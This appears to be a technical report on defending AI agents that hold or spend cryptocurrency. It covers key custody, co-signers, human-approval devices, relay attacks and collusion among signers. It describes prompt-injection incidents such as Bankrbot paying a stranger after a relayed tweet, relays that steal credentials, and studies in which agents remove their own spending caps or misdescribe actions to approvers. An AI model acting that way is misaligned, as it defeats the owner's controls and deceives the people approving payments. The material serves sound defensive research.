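Exporting a key needs stricter approval than making a payment, because one export removes every later limit. Turnkey gives an example of a rule that requires two approvers for any key export, and the agent should not be one of them.

Backups are as sensitive as the original key. Turnkey keeps encrypted copies of each wallet's secret in its main and disaster-recovery databases. A thief who decrypted one copy would control every account in that wallet.

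A thief can sometimes use recovery procedures to get a new credential without having the old one. Coinbase customers who lose the secret that authorizes signing can delete it and create another through the company's web portal. Anyone who takes over a customer's portal login might be able to do the same, so Coinbase recommends two-factor authentication. Turnkey lets users change their own credentials by default, so a thief with the agent's credential could add a second one and keep access after the firm replaces the first. Deleting the agent's user account is safer, because Turnkey says this revokes all access immediately.

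Raw signing means the signer accepts any message, even one it cannot decode. Fireblocks calls this "an insecure signing method" because criminals can trick someone into signing a valid transaction. Its policies reject raw signing by default, and Fireblocks warns of "limited Policy capabilities". At Turnkey, when the agent requests a raw signature, any rule that refers to a transaction's fields causes an error, and the policy engine skips that rule. If the skipped rule was a cap and another rule broadly permits signing, the request can pass. The firm should allow raw signing only if no other method works.

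Sambrook and Sovio's keystore can also use the same key to sign for ordinary programming tools, but those requests skip the first four layers. An agent that can run commands on the same machine could send such requests, so the researchers require a separate key for signing them.

Software updates can replace the code that enforces the rules. At Turnkey, several operators each hold a share of the master secret that an enclave needs to start. Before contributing their shares, they build the new release themselves and compare its hash with the attestation. AWS writes that this prevents any single engineer from changing an enclave or reconstructing the secret. Enough operators acting together could do both, and Turnkey's threat model treats them as trusted. Customers can notice an unexpected release only if they keep checking the hashes.

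Finally, an administrator who can edit the rules can get around them. At Coinbase, an API key with policy management enabled can change policies, and Coinbase's *Update policy* states that a change applies to every account using the policy. If the research firm left such a key on the agent's server, a thief who stole it could raise the $100 limit before making a payment.

### Can a custodian be trusted instead?

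Custodians and wallet companies argue that agents should never hold keys. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* says its enclaves never expose keys, "even to Coinbase". Catena's *Binding Policy to Money* claims that neither the agent nor Catena can move funds alone. AWS writes that even a fully compromised agent cannot move money except as Turnkey's rules allow.

The argument is strong against theft, because a language model that reads emails and web pages is a poor place to keep a secret, and a credential that the firm can cancel is much less dangerous than a key. But these companies' claims are about moving money, and none rules out freezing it. Turnkey's enclaves cannot sign if its coordinator stops passing on requests. Ethereum IPTF calls an operator's refusal to co-sign the core remaining risk, and also warns that operators may become insolvent.

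A custodian that holds the only key and writes the rules can spend the money itself, and so can a thief inside its systems. The attacker at Binance apparently did this through the exchange's own signing service. An enclave or a required customer signature makes such misuse harder, as long as the company's staff cannot change the code or the rules on their own.

Customers often rely on key export to escape a freeze, but export is one of the easiest ways to bypass the spending rules. It also fails in an emergency if the provider has to run the enclave that performs it. The customer would have to export the key in advance and keep a copy that can spend without limit. A smart account with a delayed recovery path avoids this, because the customer can replace an unresponsive signer without any key leaving the place where it was created.

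## When the agent is compromised

An agent can request a bad payment even when every key is safe. This usually happens in one of four ways:

- Someone plants an instruction in text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows it as if the owner had written it.
- A dishonest relay between the agent and its language model changes the model's answer, so the agent's software proposes a payment that the model never suggested.
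- Faulty software around the model loses information, for example about which payments the agent has already made.
- The model makes a plain error, such as reading a price in cents as a price in dollars.

In each case, the co-signer receives a correctly signed request from the right agent. Better models reduce the risk but do not remove it. In Ghosh's 20 test sessions, most planted instructions failed, but both models tested proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, and a payee list blocked the deposit.

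### Two losses without a stolen key

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request, sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger. The tokens came from a wallet that the bot's maker, Bankr, had created for the account of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), values them at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the transfer from public posts. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order to pay.

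An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, but its developer said the latest rewrite of the software omitted the block. The developer also reported that 80% of the money was returned, but the recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation.

A list of permitted payees would have stopped the transfer, unless the stranger's address was on it. A daily cap would also have stopped it, if the cap covered DRB. Some caps count only stablecoins and would not have applied to this payment.

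The other loss involved no attacker. Lobstar Wilde was a trading bot that bought tokens and gave them to people on social media. One user asked it for 4 SOL, a digital currency, worth about $320 by the estimate in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026 the bot sent that user its entire holding of a memecoin, worth $441,000 according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026).

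The OECD entry attributes the loss to a misread request, but the bot's maker, Nik Pash, gives a different cause. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted under the name pashpashpash, he writes that he found the bot stuck on an error about an overlong tool name and started a new session, which erased the conversation. According to a summary by the news site SolanaFloor, the bot still had its notes about buying tokens and sending them to people, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens it already owned. It bought a few more, saw 52 million in the wallet, treated them all as the new purchase, and sent them.

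Lobstar Wilde existed to send tokens to strangers, so a payee list would not have suited it. A cap of $500 per payment would have allowed a $320 gift and refused a $441,000 one. Pash could also have kept most of the tokens in a wallet that the bot could not spend from. As Hua and colleagues point out, a cap or a payee rule checks the payment itself, so it works no matter how somebody persuaded the agent.

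### Relays that change the model's answers

A relay, which gives an agent access to several models, has to decrypt each request and answer to forward them. It can therefore read any secret in the messages and change a proposed payment. Model providers do not protect their answers in a way that would let the agent detect such a change.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays from online shops and marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen relays touched cloud credentials that the researchers planted as bait, and one used a researcher's private key to take ether. Two relays hid their behaviour until certain conditions were met, so a few trial requests might not have revealed it.

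Nine of 428 relays is about 2%, but the sample came from marketplaces and public lists, so this is not an estimate for relays run by established companies. The researchers also set up poorly secured decoys, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was set to act without asking a person first.

For the research firm, a changed address is easier to handle than malicious code, because the co-signer compares the payee with its own list. Malicious code running on the agent's server can use the agent's key and credentials even if the model proposes nothing.

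### Sealing a relay in an enclave

The firm can avoid relays by connecting directly to the model provider. If it wants to keep a relay's convenience, it can look for one whose operator cannot read or change the messages. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, present such a design, called AEGIS. It moves the part of the relay that handles messages into an enclave:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code. The firm, or a coding agent that works for it, reviews the code, builds it and records the hash of the result.
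2. A small program on the firm's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. This must contain the recorded hash, a fresh random number and a hash of the current connection's certificate.
3. The program sends the agent's request only if all three match.
4. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary servers which provider and account to use. They answer with a name, and the enclave looks up the address in a list built into its own code, so the servers cannot redirect the request elsewhere.
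5. The enclave forwards the request and the answer unchanged and gives the operator only usage figures, which it needs for billing.

The check has to come before the request, because a relay that fails a later check has already read the message.

Xie and colleagues tested four kinds of attack: changed instructions to the agent's tools, swapped software packages, changes that take effect only after a trigger, and theft of secrets. All four succeeded against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. The AEGIS enclave adds about 6 milliseconds per request. Reviewing the code takes more effort, although the part that handles messages is only 851 lines long. When the researchers planted ten faults in that part, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

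AEGIS assumes that the model and its provider are honest. It delivers planted instructions unaltered, like any other content, so a malicious web page can still mislead the agent. The operator can see the size and timing of messages and can delay or refuse them. The design does not cover attacks that extract an enclave's secrets by observing the hardware, such as its timing or power use.

### Spending within the limit

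Even with the co-signer's payee list and daily limit, an attacker who controls the firm's agent can spend $100 a day with permitted sellers until the firm stops the agent. Every signature will be valid, and the account's history will look like that of a busy agent.

The payee list determines whether the attacker can profit. If all the permitted sellers are honest, the attacker can waste the firm's money but not collect it, and the firm may be able to get refunds. An attacker who is also a permitted seller can collect the full $100 a day. The same may happen if the list contains the address of a marketplace where anyone can open a shop.

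Insurance may not cover this loss. Hua and colleagues propose that agent providers deposit money to back specific promises, such as never to pay a merchant outside an approved list or exceed a cap per payment. If the records show that the agent broke a promise, the user receives a payout fixed in advance. Across three sets of test tasks, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. But a compromised agent that stays within the cap and buys useless data from a permitted seller breaks neither promise, so the firm would receive nothing.

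### What tighter rules cost

The firm can reduce the damage with a shorter payee list, a smaller budget, or a check that each purchase fits the task it gave the agent. Such a check would flag an order for football statistics placed by an agent assigned to research oil prices, even if the seller is on the payee list.

A language model can perform this check. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 models compared proposed actions with a user's task. Given accurate descriptions of the actions, the models refused 98% of the attacks but also 16% of the harmless requests. Placeholder text in the test material caused most of these mistaken refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The researchers also chose harmless requests that resembled attacks, so the models might wrongly refuse ordinary purchases less often.

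On a normal day, the agent might try to buy 1,000 pages at half a cent each and a $40 dataset from known sellers, plus a $3 file from a new seller, for a total of $48.

| Rules | What a compromised agent can spend | What an honest agent cannot buy that day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a day, known sellers only | $100 a day with known sellers | The $3 file, until somebody adds the seller |
| $20 a day, any seller | $20 a day with anyone | The $40 dataset |
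| $100 a day, any seller, with a purpose check | $100 a day on purchases that appear to fit the task | About 20 purchases, if the check wrongly refuses 2% |

Allowlists cost little to check, but they can keep agents from completing their work, as Ghosh's tests of one showed. Small budgets are worst for agents that occasionally need something expensive. Purpose checks allow more varied purchases but cost more to run. The 6,120 decisions in Kodathala and colleagues' study cost $8.48, or about 0.14 cents each, which is a quarter of the median x402 payment. The checker also has to get the task directly from the firm, because a compromised agent could misstate the task to justify a purchase.

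The firm could use the payee list and a small budget for everyday pages, and have a person decide whether to approve the dataset and the new seller. This blocks less useful work than refusing both, but the firm then depends on the approval step.

### Payments above the limit

A request to raise the limit needs at least as much care as a request for one large payment, because a higher limit applies to every later payment. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get agents built on seven of ten language models to remove their own spending caps without the required human approval.

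Kodathala and colleagues say an approval protects the owner only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce it and it names exactly the action that follows. A "yes" in the agent's own chat window gives no protection because the agent can write it. A tap on a separate phone is better, but if the tap only approves letting the agent continue, a compromised agent can use it for any payment.

### Why the agent's machine cannot carry an approval

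Breckenridge and colleagues study what they call an inalienable human-in-the-loop. This is an approval scheme that works even if the agent has taken over the person's computer. In the simplest setting, a person uses that computer to communicate with a service, such as the firm's co-signer, and has no other connection to it. The scheme should meet two requirements:

- If the person approves a payment and nobody interferes, the co-signer accepts the approval.
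- The co-signer never accepts an approval that the person did not give.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no scheme can meet both requirements in this setting. Suppose that the agent wants a $5,000 payment:

1. The agent starts the approval process but does not show the request to the person.
2. It runs a copy of the steps that the person would follow. It can do this because it sees everything that the co-signer sends to the person.
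3. It sends the co-signer the reply that a person who agreed would have sent.
4. The co-signer receives exactly what it would receive from a real approval. It has to accept real approvals, so it accepts this one too.

A more complicated procedure does not help, because the agent can copy that too. The proof assumes that the person and the co-signer share no secret at the start. They could agree on a password in person, but the agent would learn it the first time the person typed it into the computer and could then use it for other payments.

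### What a trusted device needs

A separate device can solve this problem if the agent can imitate neither the person to the device nor the device to the co-signer. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a working scheme exists exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The device can show the person something that the agent cannot read, or the person can send the device something that the agent cannot forge.
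- The co-signer can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the co-signer something that the agent cannot forge.

For example, a device with a private screen can show the payment with a random code. The person types the code into the ordinary computer, and the device signs the payment when it receives the right code. The agent cannot approve the payment without the person because it never sees the code on the screen.

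Alternatively, the person can press a button on the device, as long as software cannot imitate the press. Because the press doesn't specify an amount or recipient, the device also needs a screen whose contents the agent cannot fake. Otherwise the agent could display "$40 to the data seller" on the computer while the device signs a $5,000 payment.

The device usually signs with its own key. The co-signer needs attestation that the key belongs to the device, because the agent could otherwise register its own key.

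Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. A weak scheme works if the person is honest, but a person who is tired of approving requests could hand the agent the means to approve them. A strong scheme prevents this too, which requires a key that nobody can export or lend to the agent. They classify common devices as follows:

| Device | Protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
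| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Strong | Own screen and input, and a key that cannot leave the device |
| Wultra Talisman, a security token with a screen and keypad | Strong | The same |
| Phone with the researchers' Countersign app | Strong | Protected key, fingerprint or face check, and evidence that the software is genuine |
| Bank card reader with a card | Weak | The person can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
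| Security key without a screen | None | The person cannot see what the key signs |
| Ordinary push-approval app | None | The service has no proof of where the key is |
| Authenticator app that shows login codes | None | A code does not name an action, and the secret behind it can be copied |
| Code sent by text message or email | None | The agent may be able to read it, and it does not name an action |

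Even a Ledger wallet does not qualify with the apps it normally runs, because none of them gives the service the necessary proof.

### Countersign

Countersign is a prototype that turns an ordinary phone or a Ledger wallet into such a device. If the firm used it on an Android phone, registration and approval would work like this:

1. The phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware. The hardware never releases the key and requires a fingerprint or face check for every signature.
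2. The phone sends the public key to the co-signer, with a certificate from the hardware that describes these restrictions.
3. When the agent requests a payment above the limit, the co-signer sends the payment's details to the phone.
4. The app shows the details and blocks other apps from drawing over them. If the person agrees, they use the fingerprint reader and the phone signs exactly those details.
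5. The co-signer checks the signature and a fresh statement from Google that the phone's operating system and the app are unmodified.

A compromised agent can make a request appear on the phone but cannot approve it. It can also stop an approval from reaching the co-signer.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested the system on an Android phone, an iPhone and a Ledger wallet. The server program has about 1,000 lines of core code, and each app has about 150. On the iPhone, they have to assume that Apple's restrictions on the operating system are intact, because Apple provides only limited evidence of this. The Ledger version doesn't rely on a phone's operating system, but the owner has to buy the device.

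Countersign deliberately has no backup of the signing key, so someone who loses the phone has to register a new one. The firm should protect this replacement registration as carefully as the original. The researchers assume that the service can tie the right person to the right device, but an attacker who managed to register their own phone could approve payments.

### Making the approval name the payment

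An approval can come from the right person and still authorize the wrong payment. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks that run agents and could measure the link between an approval and an action in eight of them. In four of those eight, someone with access to the paused task or to the software that resumes it could change the action after the person had approved it. By the researchers' reading, none of the frameworks produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

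AP2's mandates resisted the attacks of this kind that the researchers ran. However, AP2's sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chose, while the mandate identifies the payee by a separate code, so two different payees can look the same on the screen. A mandate's budget limits total spending across several payments only if the company using AP2 keeps a running total and supplies it for each check.

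Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up) to show how an approval can cover the exact action. A trusted server, separate from the agent, handles the request:

1. The agent sends the server a proposed payment. The server converts it into a standard description with every detail, including all recipients, and computes a digest of it.
2. The server's rules decide whether to allow the payment, refuse it or ask a person.
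3. If a person has to decide, the server creates a card from the description and shows it on the person's phone. The agent's own explanation appears only in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the person agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a value computed from the digest and a number that identifies this approval.
5. The server carries out the description it stored, once. If the agent submits different details, the server refuses.

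The server's work takes a few milliseconds, not counting network delays. The passkey does not display the payment, so the person relies on the server's page to show the same payment that the passkey signs. Breckenridge and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, requires the device that holds the key to show what it signs.

### What the tests of ASU found

ASU's two main features prevent different attacks. One of them, signing the digest, prevents changes after the approval. In the tests, when the approval did not name the action, an attacker could always change the payment, reuse the approval or extend it to another recipient. None of these attacks worked against ASU.

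The card matters when the agent lies about what it is about to do. The researchers compared it with a screen on which the agent describes the action in its own words:

| Approver | Measured | Agent's description | ASU's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares the displayed action with the task | Attacks that succeeded | 54% | 3% |
| Program that believes the agent's explanation | Attacks that succeeded | 54% | 54%, or 5% without the explanation |
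| 15 language models | Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| 15 language models | Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one example, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when shown the card, which listed it. The same trick would work with a payment to two payees. The remaining 3% in the first row are actions that the rules allowed without requiring approval.

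The second row is a reason to leave the agent's explanation off the card. The friendly explanation did not mislead the language models, but a person in a hurry might read it and skip the rest of the card.

Showing the same card on a separate phone instead of the agent's machine made no measurable difference. This result is consistent with the theorem of Breckenridge and colleagues, because the attackers in these tests never controlled the machine's display.

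### Tired approvers

Neither study tested whether people read what they approve. Breckenridge and colleagues left the question out of their model, and Kodathala and colleagues used simulated people and language models. The simulations suggest that repeated requests are a serious weakness. When a compromised agent could send unlimited requests, a simulated approver who sometimes missed details always eventually approved an attack.

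ASU allows one waiting request per session and locks out an agent after three refusals. Even with these limits, flooding succeeded in 45% to 60% of the trials. The limits also let a compromised agent block payments by filling the only slot with a useless request or getting itself locked out on purpose.

Asking for approval less often may help if the remaining requests are the important ones. In a simulation where each request made the approver more careless, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, mostly through actions that the rules allowed without approval. The researchers chose the rate at which the approver tired, and other rates change the order of these results.

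Asking for approval only when a payment exceeds a threshold has the same weakness as a per-payment limit, because a compromised agent can split a large purchase into small ones. In the ASU tests, splitting always worked without a running total of payments and never worked with one.

Another way to reduce requests is to let the person approve similar payments in advance. In ASU, each advance approval has a fixed recipient, a maximum total, a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. In one test, an attacker tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. Offering advance approval reduced the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive simulated approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because a single careless tap also approved later actions. If the research firm's agent needs more than $100 a day for a project, staff could approve an extra $300 for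 one named seller until Friday instead of raising the daily limit for every seller.

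## Collusion and shared points of failure

The research firm's controls rely on the agent, the gateway, the co-signer and the recovery-key holder not all failing at once. But two of them may collude, or a single fault may affect both.

### What each pair gains

The table assumes that every payment needs signatures from the co-signer and either the agent or the recovery key, and that the gateway holds no key.

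| Pair | Most they can take | What else they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and gateway | $100 a day, spent with approved sellers | Time, because the gateway can hide the spending |
| Gateway and co-signer | Nothing | A freeze that looks like a technical fault |
| Gateway and merchant | $100 a day, if the merchant is an approved seller | Several payments for one order |
| Co-signer and recovery-key holder | All $5,000 | Secrecy from the agent, which takes no part |

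The agent and the co-signer could also take everything, because together they form a qualified set.

A compromised agent can spend up to its limit without help, but a dishonest gateway can hide the spending so that it continues for longer. Suppose the firm checks its balance only through the gateway, and false reports delay discovery from 2.5 days to 9.5. A rolling limit of $100 a day then allows a loss of $1,000 instead of $300.

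A gateway and a merchant can collude to charge an agent twice for one order. The agent signs a $40 payment for a dataset, the gateway submits it, and the merchant receives the money. Both then report that the payment failed, so the agent signs another. The signed fields bind even a compromised facilitator, as You and colleagues found, but they do not prevent this double charge because the right merchant receives the right amount on time. Tying the payment to an order does not help either, because the merchant checks the order. The agent can detect the false report by looking up the first payment's nonce on the blockchain before it signs again.

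Even if the gateway and the co-signer collude, they cannot pay anyone without a second key, but they can freeze the account and blame the network. They could steal only if the gateway also held a key, as in a two-of-three account. In a payment channel, colluding intermediaries can steal by publishing an old balance, as in LNGate.

The co-signer and the recovery-key holder are the most dangerous pair in the table. An employee who can open the safe holding the recovery key needs only one accomplice at the co-signer. The firm can reduce this risk by delaying payments made with the recovery key for 24 hours, so that another employee can cancel them. The firm rarely uses that key, so the delay would hold up few payments.

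Splitting the recovery key among several people prevents any one of them from stealing with it, but creates another group that could collude. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025) points out that when servers hold shares of a user's signing key, nothing stops enough of them from signing unauthorized payments or rebuilding the key. Rebuilding the key is worse, because whoever has it can sign alone from then on.

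*Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) examines this problem in an inheritance protocol where people recruited on an open market hold shares for decades. They can pool their shares without leaving a trace, and a briber can pay them without either side having to trust the other. In the paper's revised protocol, the pooled shares reveal nothing by themselves. The firm could do something similar by keeping an encrypted recovery key in the safe and splitting only the password, so that people who pooled their shares would also have to get into the safe.

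### When a key holder demands a ransom

A co-signer with a veto cannot steal the $5,000 alone, but it can refuse to sign until the firm pays a ransom. If the firm has no other way to reach its money, it might rationally pay almost $5,000. After signing once, the co-signer keeps its veto over whatever remains in the account, so if the firm pays at all, it should pay only for a signature that moves the whole balance out of the account.

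A small balance limits the ransom a co-signer can demand. A ransom above $300 makes no sense if the account holds only $300. A delayed recovery path also limits the ransom, because the firm loses only time by refusing. If each day without access costs the firm $20, a 30-day wait costs $600, and the firm has no reason to pay more than that.

The firm could also arrange to replace the co-signer by giving a week's notice, signed with the agent's key and the recovery key. If the existing co-signer can cancel the change, the firm can still replace one that has gone out of business, but a hostile co-signer will cancel every attempt. If nobody can cancel it, a thief with both keys can install their own co-signer and empty the account.

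One solution is to give the cancellation key to somebody who holds no other key, such as the firm's lawyer. The lawyer can stop a thief, and a hostile co-signer would need the lawyer's help to block its own replacement.

A key holder can also gain a veto after the firm has set up the account. In a two-of-three account, no single holder can block a payment at first. If the firm loses one key, every payment needs both of the others, so either remaining holder can block payments and demand a ransom. The firm should replace a lost key while the other two holders are still cooperating.

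### How separate signers fail together

In April 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The bridge released tokens on one blockchain when a verifier confirmed a matching event on another. The verifier was a committee of signing servers, all run by LayerZero Labs. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes the attack:

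1. On 6 March, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, which let them steal credentials for the company's cloud systems.
2. In April, they altered the software on computers that told the signing servers what was happening on the blockchain. These computers gave false answers to the signing servers but correct ones to the company's monitoring tools.
3. On 18 April, they flooded an outside data provider with traffic, so the signing servers had to rely entirely on the altered computers.
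4. About an hour later, the verifier confirmed a false message and the bridge released the tokens.

The attackers did not need the signers' keys. A larger committee would not have helped if its members had read the same false data.

KelpDAO had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. A second verifier would have made the attack harder, provided it got its data from a different source than the first. LayerZero Labs now refuses to act as the only required verifier. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, the company conceded that it should not have been the only verifier for high-value transactions.

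Multichain, another bridge, split its signing key among servers run by several operators, but all the servers were under one cloud account. Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May 2023. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team's explanation that the account was Zhaojun's personal one and that the operators had lost access. The police also took Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*. The operators could not sign transactions or repair the system.

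Signers at different companies may still use the same software library. Verichains, in an analysis of threshold ECDSA, explains how leaked intermediate values can expose the whole key. The signature satisfies

s = k(m + r·d),

where d is the private key and k is the sum of secret one-time numbers, one from each signer. Anyone can see s, m and r, so someone who learns k can solve for the key: d = (s/k − m)/r. If m = 10, r = 4, k = 2 and s = 140, then d = (70 − 10)/4 = 15. A faulty library that leaks every signer's one-time number can therefore expose the key during a single payment, even if all the signers keep their shares secret.

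A shared price feed can cause two checks to fail at once. If the co-signer and the smart account use the same outdated price for ether, both will approve the same excessive payment.

One company can also fill several roles. In Wang and colleagues' data from 2025, Coinbase's facilitator handled 77 million of about 120 million x402 transactions. Coinbase also offers wallets for agents, so a firm could easily end up using it as both gateway and key custodian. An outage at Coinbase could then stop both services.

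Syed and colleagues warn that shared administrator credentials, approval interfaces or recovery secrets can turn separate services into a single point of failure. Their protocol therefore needs an honest checker in every qualified set. They advise providers to list every route that can produce a valid signature, including backup recovery, vendor maintenance, emergency procedures and wallet upgrades. For each route, the research firm could ask whether one person or one stolen login would be enough to use it.

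### One language model as agent and reviewer

If the same language model runs the agent and reviews its payments, a planted instruction that works on the agent may also work on the reviewer. Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces this risk.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models with planted instructions. They then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used software to develop attacks on small models and tried those attacks on larger ones.

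| Study | Model on which the attack first worked | Model tried next | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B, same family | About 25–36% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, same family | Over 10% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
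| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

In the first four rows, models from the same family appear to share weaknesses, but differences in robustness could explain much of this. GPT-5 resists planted instructions far better than small open models from any developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are in the same family, yet attacks that worked on Haiku succeeded no more than 10% of the time on Opus.

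Whether an attack on one model also works on another seems to depend more on how robust the models are than on whether they belong to the same family. Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on less robust ones, while the reverse is much less common. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. Planted instructions that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

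*Manifold of Failure* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that model family determines whether models share failures. It maps the kinds of input on which five models misbehave and measures the overlap between each pair, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Three Claude models had overlaps of 0.48 to 0.55 with each other, but Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, from different companies, had an overlap of 0.69.

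These tests measured whether models misbehaved, not how well they reviewed another agent's payments, and most of the models date from 2025. Still, the firm should not treat a second model as an independent check. If a planted instruction fools the agent 5% of the time and the reviewer also fails 5% of the time, both fail in 0.25% of cases when the failures are independent. If the reviewer fails in 60% of the cases where the agent does, both fail in 3%.

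A cheap reviewer that is weaker than the agent is a poor choice, because an attack that works against the agent will probably work against the reviewer too. Keeping the planted text away from the reviewer is likely to help more than changing the model. The reviewer can check the decoded payment against the firm's instructions without seeing the web page that misled the agent.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

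Suppose an attacker has a chance p of compromising any one signer in a year, and the signers fail independently. An attacker who needs two particular signers succeeds with probability p². Now add a shared cause, such as a common cloud account, which compromises all of them with probability c. The total becomes

c + (1 − c)p².

With p = 1% and c = 0.5%, the risk rises from 0.01% to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as much. If any two of three signers can approve a payment and the signers fail independently, the risk is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%.

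| Signers the attacker needs | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One particular signer | 1% | 1.50% |
| Two particular signers | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has reliable failure rates for such signers. In this example, making the shared cause less likely reduces risk more than adding a signer does. Requiring a third signer lowers the risk only from 0.51% to 0.50%, while halving the chance of the shared cause and keeping two signers lowers it to 0.26%. Even a shared cause with a probability of 0.01% a year would double the risk that two signers have from independent failures alone.

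Ethereum IPTF recommends running signing nodes in separate operational domains, but warns that spreading them out can make it harder to keep enough of them available.

### Finding out who signed

After a theft, an on-chain multisignature shows which keys signed, but with an ordinary threshold signature the firm has to rely on logs that the culprits may control.

An accountable threshold signature solves part of this problem, because a tracing procedure can identify a group of signers that must have taken part. Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that a signed list of the signers' names would not be enough, because the signers could list someone else. Bitcoin's multisignature is already accountable because it consists of separate signatures from separate keys.

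Holders of an ordinary threshold key can replace their shares in case one has leaked, but accountable schemes did not previously allow this without a new public key. Boneh and colleagues give several solutions, one of which uses two layers:

1. The holders share a long-term key. At the start of each period, such as a day, they refresh their shares without changing its public key.
2. They create new signing keys for that period.
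3. All of them together use the long-term key to sign the period's new public key.
4. For a payment, the required number of holders sign with the new keys. The complete signature contains the period's public key, the long-term signature on it, and the signature on the payment.

Refreshing the key shares each period prevents a thief from combining shares stolen in different periods. A thief who steals enough shares within one period can still sign payments forever, because the account's public key never changes. One missing holder can also prevent the refresh, because the long-term key needs every holder.

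Boneh and colleagues suggest that refreshing shares could have made thefts like the one from Multichain's bridge harder. Refreshing would not protect against someone who controls a cloud account containing all the servers, because that person could copy every share on the same day.

A firm may want to trace its signers without showing the public who they are. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, describes a signature that allows this. In outline, the signers produce an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a proof that the encrypted signature is valid. Anyone can check the proof, but only the holder of a tracing key can decrypt the signature and identify the signers.

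The tracing-key holder then becomes another point of failure. Boneh and Komlo suggest that several parties could share the tracing key, and *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) proposes a decentralized alternative.

Tracing identifies keys, not people, so an employee whose key was stolen will look guilty. It does not return the money. It also cannot prove that a co-signer refused to sign, because a refusal produces no signature. The firm should keep its own record of requests and replies in case of a dispute.

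Holders could also sell their key shares instead of signing. They could hide the shares in a program that rebuilds the key once a buyer supplies the missing shares. Investigators can sometimes identify the sellers by giving the program dummy shares and studying its output. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *TSS-PV* that if anyone can verify the shares, the program can detect the dummies and return no output.

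### What a deposit pays

A deposit can compensate the owner if its terms cover the failure. In an example from Hua and colleagues, an agent provider deposits 1 ether to back a promise that its agent will email only people on a list. A user can claim 0.1 ether for a violation under these terms:

- The user posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails.
- The provider has three days to submit its records. If it does not, or if they do not match the hashes it published earlier, the user wins.
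- A verifier, which both sides have to trust, decides the claim.
- Each promise pays out at most once per session.

The payout is fixed, so a user who loses $5,000 still receives 0.1 ether. The deposit also covers only ten claims. If a shared software fault makes 100 agents break the promise on the same day, the first ten successful claims use up the deposit, and the other users must wait until the provider adds more money.
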